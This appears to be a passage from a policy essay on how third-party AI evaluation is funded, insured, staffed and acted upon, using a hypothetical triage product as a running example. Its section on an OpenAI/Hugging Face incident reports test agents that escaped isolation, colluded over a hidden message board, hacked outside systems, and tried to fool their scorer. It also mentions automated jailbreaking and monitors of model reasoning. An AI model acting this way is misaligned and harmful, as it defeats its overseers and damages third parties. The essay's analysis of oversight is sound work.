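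Nuclear power offers a partial model. Each American reactor operator buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The industry's own safety institute inspects plants, and its ratings affect what operators pay to insure their property. Six or seven frontier developers could set up a similar arrangement, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' testing. But the law also limits the nuclear industry's liability, so the public bears any loss beyond the fund. With a similar limit for AI developers, the public could bear most of the loss from an AI catastrophe.

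### Will insurers pay for good tests?

Insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers usually do much less to reduce risk than enthusiasts claim. If an insurer spends heavily on learning how to prevent losses, its rivals may copy what it learns, and its customers can leave after a year, taking the benefit of their safer operations to another insurer. Raising the premium, lowering the coverage limit or excluding the risk is often cheaper than finding out how to make a product safer.

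The figures for Callboard support them. If its maker paid £20,000 a year for insurance and the insurer spent half of that on inspection, as HSB once did with boilers, the £10,000 would pay for three afternoons of trial questions but not the £60,000 test. Insurers could share the cost of the test, as they did when they supported Underwriters Laboratories, or require Callboard's maker to pay for it, which the maker would accept only if it badly needed the cover.

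PIP also had an insurer, Allianz, which covered its liability from 2005 to 2010 and later asked the courts to void the contract because PIP had lied about its gel, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. An appeal court held Allianz liable in principle but limited the cover to women who had received their implants in mainland France or Monaco. Allianz also protested that the authorities had forced it to insure PIP, the newspaper reported. Compulsory insurance creates customers, but an insurer that can't refuse a client loses its strongest means of demanding a better test.

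Insurance premiums alone are also unlikely to fund a huge evaluation industry. Deloitte has projected that AI insurance premiums could reach about $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032. Even if insurers spent half of that on evaluation, evaluators would earn only about $2.4 billion a year. Larger sums would have to come from companies that pay for their own tests to qualify for cover.

### AIUC's standard, audit and insurance

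The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) maintains a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, certifies agents against it and offers insurance for them. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

To certify an agent, an accredited auditor reviews its code, settings and logs, and testers then send it thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits. Schellman, another AIUC-1 auditor, says it collects the audit evidence while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests and updates the standard every quarter. Quarterly updates suit AI much better than a standard that takes six years to write, though a customer needs to check which edition a certificate refers to.

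KPMG was the first Big Four firm to obtain a certificate, CFO Dive reported. The certificate is for an agent that interviews KPMG's staff by voice to record their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG cautioned that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced the joint offering that adds AIUC-1 certification to a SOC 2 examination. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two parts complement each other, because the accountant can establish whether Callboard's maker controls who sees patients' messages, and the quarterly tests can show whether a hostile message makes Callboard reveal them. But a general test for agents won't necessarily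 include enough medical emergencies to measure how many Callboard misses. Desai of Schellman also warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results without expert, independent assessors.

AIUC's combination of roles could make its tests stricter or more lenient. A certifier that pays claims loses money when it passes a dangerous agent, and this incentive made HSB's inspections useful. But AIUC also earns money from each certificate and each policy. If it kept £2,000 from a £20,000 premium while another insurer paid the claims, it would gain more from an extra sale than from a strict test. If it had to pay the first £200,000 of every claim, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of a claim that large would cancel out the £2,000. Buyers of an AIUC-1 certificate should ask who pays when a certified agent causes harm, and how much of the loss AIUC bears.

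## Money, people and computing power for evaluators

An evaluation firm has to build a test before it can sell one. Suppose the small firm that tests products like Callboard spends £300,000 writing patient messages, paying doctors to agree on the correct answers and checking whether scores predict missed emergencies in real use. At £20,000 of profit per client, it needs 15 clients to earn that money back, and it must find them before the messages leak or go out of date. Until it finds them, someone else has to fund it. Evaluators of frontier models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they need a lot of computing power, access to unreleased models and specialists whom developers also want to hire.

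### What evaluators have to spend

The best-known evaluators have very different budgets. Besides the two government institutes and METR, the table includes Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and runs a hard mathematics test; Arena, a company that ranks models by public votes; and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability.

| Evaluator | Money | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
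| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | UK government |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in 2026 | US government |
| METR | About $8.2 million in 2025 | Mainly donors |
| Epoch AI | $26.1 million in grants in 2026 | Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder |
| Arena | Sales at a rate of over $30 million a year in December 2025 | AI companies |
| Irregular | $80 million raised by September 2025 | Investors |

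The rows aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's total is the sum of three grants listed on Epoch AI's *Support us* page. These grants may cover several years and pay for much besides evaluation. METR's figure comes from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a charity database, and is less reliable than the government budgets.

The UK's AI Security Institute is by far the richest public evaluator. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing and more than 100 technical staff, compared with a few dozen people at METR. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October, but did not specify the period the money would cover.

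CAISI has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and Congress hasn't settled how much more it should get. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill authorising $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many top technical experts it could hire.

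Money wouldn't fix everything at CAISI, which has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This turnover could make it harder to recruit specialists who have the option of working for a frontier developer.

### What a serious evaluation costs

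Evaluators have no standard price for testing a frontier model, partly because the work varies so much. Even jobs that cover less than a whole model differ widely in length. The British institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

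A fuller evaluation might take eight people eight weeks, or about 1.3 person-years. At $250,000 per person per year, including overheads, staff would cost roughly $330,000. At $1 million per person per year, which is closer to what a frontier developer might pay its best researchers, they would cost $1.3 million.

Computing can be cheap by comparison. In 2025 a Princeton-led project ran nine models through nine tests of AI agents, about 22,000 runs, for around $40,000. But an agent that works for many hours uses far more computing than one that stops after ten minutes. At $200 a run, a thousand runs would cost $200,000.

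Human comparison is the fastest-growing expense. To judge how hard a task is, METR pays skilled people to attempt it. One collection of tasks it described in 2025 used 563 human attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $150,000. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research on what it would be like to work with models that can do 200-hour tasks. Paying three people to attempt each of 50 such tasks at the same rate would cost $3 million, more than a third of METR's 2025 budget. Each attempt would also take five working weeks, by which time the developer might have released another model.

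### Why evaluation is a hard business

People who can write a good test can usually earn more doing something else. Liao points out that the main skill, collecting high-quality data, is also what developers need for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Training uses far more data than testing and can be worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to the developer, whereas an evaluation firm can earn only what its customers' contracts pay for a test. Liao gives the example of three researchers who left jobs evaluating agents at Epoch AI to start a company that builds training tools for agents.

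Customers are scarce too. Any company that trains models writes its own tests, and a programmer who understands what a 10 per cent improvement on a maths test means could probably run the test without help. Executives who don't understand such a result would rather buy a recommendation than a score. Firms that sell testing software aren't much better off. Latent Space's *Production AI Engineering starts with Evals* counted well over 60 funded start-ups in and around this business, including Braintrust, which had raised $36 million. Hamel (2025), in *Q*, finds the leading products so similar that good customer support matters more than features, and often builds custom tools anyway.

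Liao's argument is strongest for general tests sold to programmers. It is much weaker when a company needs evidence to convince others. This may be why Liao found successful firms only in safety evaluation, where Irregular has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Arena has since become the clearest counterexample outside safety. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and asks visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. In September 2025 it started selling evaluations to AI companies, and four months later investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Developers pay because they can't easily recruit millions of unbiased voters themselves. LLM Stats, a newer start-up, also began with an audience. Y Combinator's *LLM Stats* reports that the company's ranking site has 500,000 monthly users. The company now also runs private tests that models are unlikely to have seen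 in training.

A ranking company that sells to the companies it ranks has a conflict of interest. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each got a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the top scorer would score about 20 points too high. Non-profits can have this conflict too. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics test and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test.

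Liao also accuses developers of encouraging employees to vote for their own models, hiring evaluators' staff, and offering evaluators free computing in return for better results. An evaluator without other income will find free computing hard to refuse.

### Who could pay until fees do

Public laboratories don't need clients, so they can test models that nobody will pay to have tested, such as Chinese ones. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted that the administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations where appropriate. But public laboratories struggle to compete on pay. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic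 was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so few people are likely to make the same choice.

A government also wants its AI companies to succeed. The Treasury package that gave the institute £120 million included £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models. Although the laboratory will look for biological threats rather than evaluate its donors, ministers who have accepted a gift that large have a reason to avoid a quarrel with the two companies.

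*Grants and challenge funds* suit work that everyone can use, such as a method for testing whether scores predict harm. The British institute has more than £15 million for grants, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one scheme for outside research on misuse and human oversight. DSIT's 2025 roadmap added plans for an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and a consortium to draw up a code of ethics and a list of the skills evaluators need. Both are sensible, but £11 million would give 22 firms £500,000 each, and they would need to find customers when it ran out. Grant applicants also tend to propose whatever the funder already likes.

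*Philanthropy* can fund evaluators quickly. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support in October. But an evaluator with one large donor depends on that donor's opinions and investments. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that spending on evaluations makes sense only alongside laws that require independent audits and action on bad results, and that evaluations distract people from passing such laws. Illinois has since weakened this argument by requiring audits, but donors should still ask whether the next million dollars would do more good funding another test or helping a legislature.

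A *levy* avoids dependence on one donor or on developers' goodwill. Gartner expects the world to spend $51 billion on generative AI models in 2027. If governments took 0.1 per cent of that, they would raise $51 million, five times CAISI's budget. But whoever sets the rate gains power over the evaluators, as with the PCAOB's levy. A voluntary fee, like the proposed clearinghouse's, also gives companies power over them.

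*Venture capital* will pay for years of losses, which most grants won't. In return, investors want the company to grow very large or be bought. A start-up with small evaluation contracts may therefore start selling training data to the developers it tests, or sell itself to a developer's business partner. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, bought Weights & Biases.

Public money or a levy is the best way to fund shared methods and tests without a natural customer. Venture capital is a reasonable way to fund testing software, because buyers can inspect the results, so a biased owner does less damage. None of these sources creates a customer for the £60,000 test of Callboard.

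### Building a workforce for military contractors

The US defence department has tried to create both the customers and the assessors for cybersecurity assessments, an effort that took more than six years. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), announced in 2019, makes contractors prove that they protect sensitive information. Companies that handle the more important kind must meet 110 security requirements, and most need an outside assessor to check their compliance every three years.

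The department relied on a new private non-profit, now called the Cyber AB, to approve assessors, but gave it no money. Its income came from fees paid by people who wanted approval. In 2020 it advertised sponsorships costing up to $500,000 and withdrew them after complaints, and its chairman left.

Would-be assessors then paid for training and waited. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler scheme and suspended the requirement while it rewrote the rules. Official assessments began only in January 2025, and the requirement started to appear in new contracts that November. Under the published schedule, most contractors could assess themselves for another year, and more contracts would require outside certification from 10 November 2026.

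The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment. At the end of 2025, fewer than 100 assessment firms had approval and only several hundred companies had certificates. If 100 firms each completed three assessments a month, they would need 21 years to assess every company once. The department put the cost for a small company at about $105,000 every three years, excluding any security improvements. At that price the programme would be worth around $2.7 billion a year, more than commercial estimates for AI evaluation today, though that includes the contractors' own staff time.

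CMMC had an easier start than AI evaluation because many contractors already had to meet the 110 requirements. Its main mistake was to encourage people to become assessors and then repeatedly postpone the date when contractors had to hire them. The EU has put certifiers in a similar position by postponing its rules for high-risk AI. A government that wants assessors should set a firm date for requiring assessments, start with the largest companies, and pay for training if it has to delay.

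### Should government do the most dangerous tests?

A private firm can't check a model's advice on nuclear weapons if the law bars it from knowing the right answers. Government laboratories have staff with security clearances who can compare a model's output with classified research. These laboratories can also handle dangerous biological material more safely than a start-up can.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier partnerships. CAISI can examine models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not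 yet released.

The agreements are voluntary and aim at "voluntary product improvements". The British institute has no regulatory power either, and developers don't tell it how they train their best models. It can still be quick and useful. In April it was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

Secrecy is the main drawback of government evaluators. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and CAISI has stopped publishing altogether. Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest that private firms mostly lack. If an agency learns that a model can break into a common type of server, it may want to use the weakness before anyone fixes it. The hiring pool is also small, since NIST requires CAISI's employees to be US citizens and generally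 to work in person.

Governments should therefore run the tests that need secrets, but a second team with security clearances should be able to check the results. Governments can also turn some secrets into tools that private evaluators can use. In 2025 America's nuclear weapons agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, and together they built a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Cybersecurity testing is harder to divide between governments and private evaluators, because many of the best hackers work for private firms. Callboard's evaluators need doctors but don't need clearances, so this division would leave most of the possible market in private hands.

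### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents and simpler programs already do much of the repetitive work of evaluation. In one British test, a program sent a chatbot thousands of prompts until the chatbot gave dangerous instructions that it had refused to give human testers. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so small firms don't have to write their own.

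Investigation is harder to automate. In 2025 Anthropic gave an AI agent a hidden-objective problem that three of four human teams had solved. The agent solved it in 13 per cent of attempts when it worked alone, and in 42 per cent when it could pool findings from many parallel investigations. Models have improved a lot since then, so agents would probably do much better now.

Grading is the easiest place to save money. Suppose an AI model grades 10,000 of Callboard's replies, and doctors regrade a random 300. If the doctors disagree with six of those grades, the AI grader's true error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent, and the doctors have had to grade only 3 per cent of the replies. The doctors' check matters because a grader built on the same model as Callboard may misread the same slang. Evaluators can reduce that risk by using a grader from another developer.

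People still have to decide which failures matter, question a developer's engineers and answer in court for the opinion they give. Automation would let a small team spend more time on those jobs, but it would also shift spending from wages to computing, and evaluators would have to buy the best models from the companies they examine. They would depend less on those companies if they could run capable open-weight models on public computing resources, as the British institute can.

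## What happens after a bad result

An evaluation is useful only if at least one of its possible results would lead someone to act differently. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Callboard misses too many emergencies, and that a cheap repair would then prevent £400,000 of harm to patients. If the maker always repairs the product after a bad result, the test prevents £100,000 of harm on average and is worth its £60,000 price. If the maker acts on only half of the bad results, the average falls to £50,000, which is less than the test costs.

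A maker that expects a test may also look for faults and fix them beforehand, in which case the evaluator sees only a good result. But it will do this only if a bad result would have consequences for it.

### From private advice to an order to stop

From weakest to strongest, a bad result can have these consequences:

- *Private advice.* The evaluator tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, for severe risks. METR later published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.
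- *Publication.* Customers, journalists and lawmakers can react too. METR could publish its Frontier Risk Report without the approval of the four developers it covered, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).
- *Loss of a certificate or insurance.* AIUC repeats its tests of certified AI agents every quarter, so an agent that got worse could lose its certificate, along with any sales or insurance that depended on it.
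- *Referral to a regulator.* The draft Great American AI Act would give evaluators seven days to report that an earlier conclusion no longer held.
- *An order to stop.* The proposed Kill Switch Act would let US federal authorities halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news story on Representative Ted Lieu's website. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing.

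The terms of an evaluation agreement can weaken the consequences of a bad result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withhold bad findings and tell the public only that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade more developers to take part, but they will appeal most to those with the most to hide.

Publication also does little if readers can't act on what they learn. The Ada Lovelace Institute blames the failure of New York City's hiring law partly on a faulty "theory of change", because the law made employers publish audits but didn't make them stop using biased tools. A rejected applicant who reads the audit can't make the employer switch software, whereas a surgery that reads a bad report on Callboard can at least buy a rival product.

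### How developers responded to 179 findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that developers act on outside evaluations. They collected reports on frontier models that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

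| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The other 154 findings, or 86 per cent, had no such response. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

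The 86 per cent of problems that the study counted as having no response may include some that developers fixed. If a developer blocked a dangerous type of request a week after an evaluator reported it, but its release notes mentioned only "improved safeguards", the study would count that as no response. Developers may also fix faults that evaluators report privately before release, as they have for the British and American government institutes. On the other hand, a developer can announce a fix that doesn't work.

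Evaluators could learn more by running the tests behind the 154 findings again on each developer's current models. If most of the problems are gone, developers probably fixed them quietly, or general progress removed them. If most remain, the low response rate would be much more worrying.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes making such follow-up routine. A company would document what it had done about each problem and why, then send this to the evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the product and check that the repair hadn't broken anything else. For example, if Callboard's maker updated it to recognise emergencies described in slang, the evaluator would also check that it hadn't started sending ambulances to people with colds.

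The paper proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. Callboard's maker and the oversight body would get the full report. A surgery would learn how the product performs in its own setting, without seeing the maker's secrets. Anonymous lessons from many evaluations, such as which faults recur, would go to a wider audience. The oversight body would know whether a developer had fixed a problem, so the developer could no longer leave outsiders guessing.

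### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and hundreds helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing by it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were worried about.

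OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's security staff didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

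OpenAI then let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They worked under several limits:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which is somewhat longer than the single week in news reports, though nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.
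- They had seven questions to answer. These didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.
- They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

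METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free model time, because three people couldn't read some 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, mostly using a model that had played a small part in the attack. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, pointed to a footnote in which one of these AI readers failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

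METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its findings. Refusing a fee evidently doesn't remove the pressure to please a developer that controls access.

### What the investigation revealed and what changed

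OpenAI and METR published separate reports on 26 August. METR's showed that the attack was far larger than people had thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that roughly 700 agents had taken part, rather than one or two. About 1,200 had used the message board. METR also quoted the models' own reasoning. OpenAI's technical report contained almost none, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, though OpenAI quoted some in its accompanying blog post.

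The public soon learned about events outside METR's remit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that another group of agents had taken over a German site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Researchers found nearly 20,000 of the agents' posts there, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). Curi reported that in September OpenAI identified six more incidents and proposed a voluntary reporting system, with outside auditors for complex cases.

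OpenAI locked away the main model, paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

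METR's report probably caused few of these changes. OpenAI had announced some of them, including pausing training and locking away the main model, before the report came out, and its planned repairs were outside METR's remit. OpenAI's own inquiry and the damage to Hugging Face are likelier causes. The report had a clearer effect on outsiders. Platformer credits it with reviving public interest in the attack, and METR's president testified to the Senate in September. OpenAI also gave outsiders access again after the embarrassing report, this time to test its monitoring system, one of the safeguards it relies on. In October METR described the three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's found several new weaknesses.

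OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the company itself had described Astra as "less monitorable". He asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from METR and Redwood, and called for mandatory audits. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios.

### Audit-washing

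*Audit-washing* means using an audit to look accountable without being accountable. A company can do this with a favourable report on a narrow question, if readers take it as approval of the whole product. Callboard's maker might advertise that independent experts had checked its records without mentioning that nobody had counted the missed emergencies. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

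Even an unfavourable report can protect a company by giving it something to cite when asked for more information. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release logs from the July incidents. His office complained in a follow-up letter that, instead of releasing them, the company had referred him to METR's report and OpenAI's own publications. One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, and that nobody should call the report independent.

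*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluators let developers carry on until someone else proves a model dangerous, when developers should have to prove it safe. A report that finds no problems then looks like permission to carry on, although the UK institute says its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

The usual reply is that partial scrutiny reveals more than none. Another LessWrong commenter called METR's report limited but much better than having only the company's version. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and without METR the public might still think that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR also listed what it hadn't examined, which helped critics decide what to ask next.

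Both sides have a point, because the report's defenders compare it with having no outside report, while many critics compare it with a compulsory investigation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, argues in the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* that AI companies could give outsiders the kind of access that nuclear and aviation companies already do, despite their trade secrets. On the evidence so far, the public learned a great deal from METR's report and hardly anyone found it reassuring. That makes it a poor example of audit-washing, and a narrow report with good news would be more dangerous.

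Researchers could measure that danger by offering 300 surgeries a version of Callboard with a known fault. A third would get no report, a third a favourable report covering only the maker's records, and a third a full report that described the fault. If surgeries were more likely to buy the product after the favourable report than with no report, that report would have done harm. Researchers could also compare limited investigations with later, fuller ones of the same incident. If the Senate inquiry found that the worst events fell outside METR's seven questions, the case for accepting such limits would be much weaker. It would be hardest to find out whether voluntary reports delay compulsory ones, because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without the voluntary reports.

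### Who should be able to stop a release

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to do after a bad result. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and outside assessors support that judgement. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". They can, but a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI objected that relying on companies' goodwill isn't enough.

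Evaluators seldom get the power to stop a release. One good reason is that weighing a model's benefits against its risks is a political judgement, which evaluators weren't elected to make, even if their tests can show that the model helps with cyberattacks. Government institutes also mostly advise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding" of how safe these systems are.

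The power could also make evaluators less honest. If a month's delay cost a developer $500 million, the developer would have a strong reason to hire the evaluator least likely to order a delay. An evaluator with a $5 million contract couldn't compensate the developer for a mistaken order, so it might hesitate even when the evidence was good. While access remains voluntary, a developer could also stop inviting any evaluator with a veto.

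Product certifiers have something close to a veto. A European notified body can keep a dangerous boiler off the market because the law sets the requirements and makes the certificate compulsory. The same arrangement would suit Callboard if a standard limited how many emergencies it could miss. Frontier models have no agreed pass mark, so a public authority should decide whether to keep them off the market, using evidence that evaluators send to it directly. The authority should have to give reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal.

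A public authority would still be too slow for an emergency like the one in July. The staff watching an experiment need to be able to stop it within minutes, as OpenAI's new rules intend, and the authority could then decide whether a dangerous system may restart. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an order to stop a model that anyone can download has to come before its release, because nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it.
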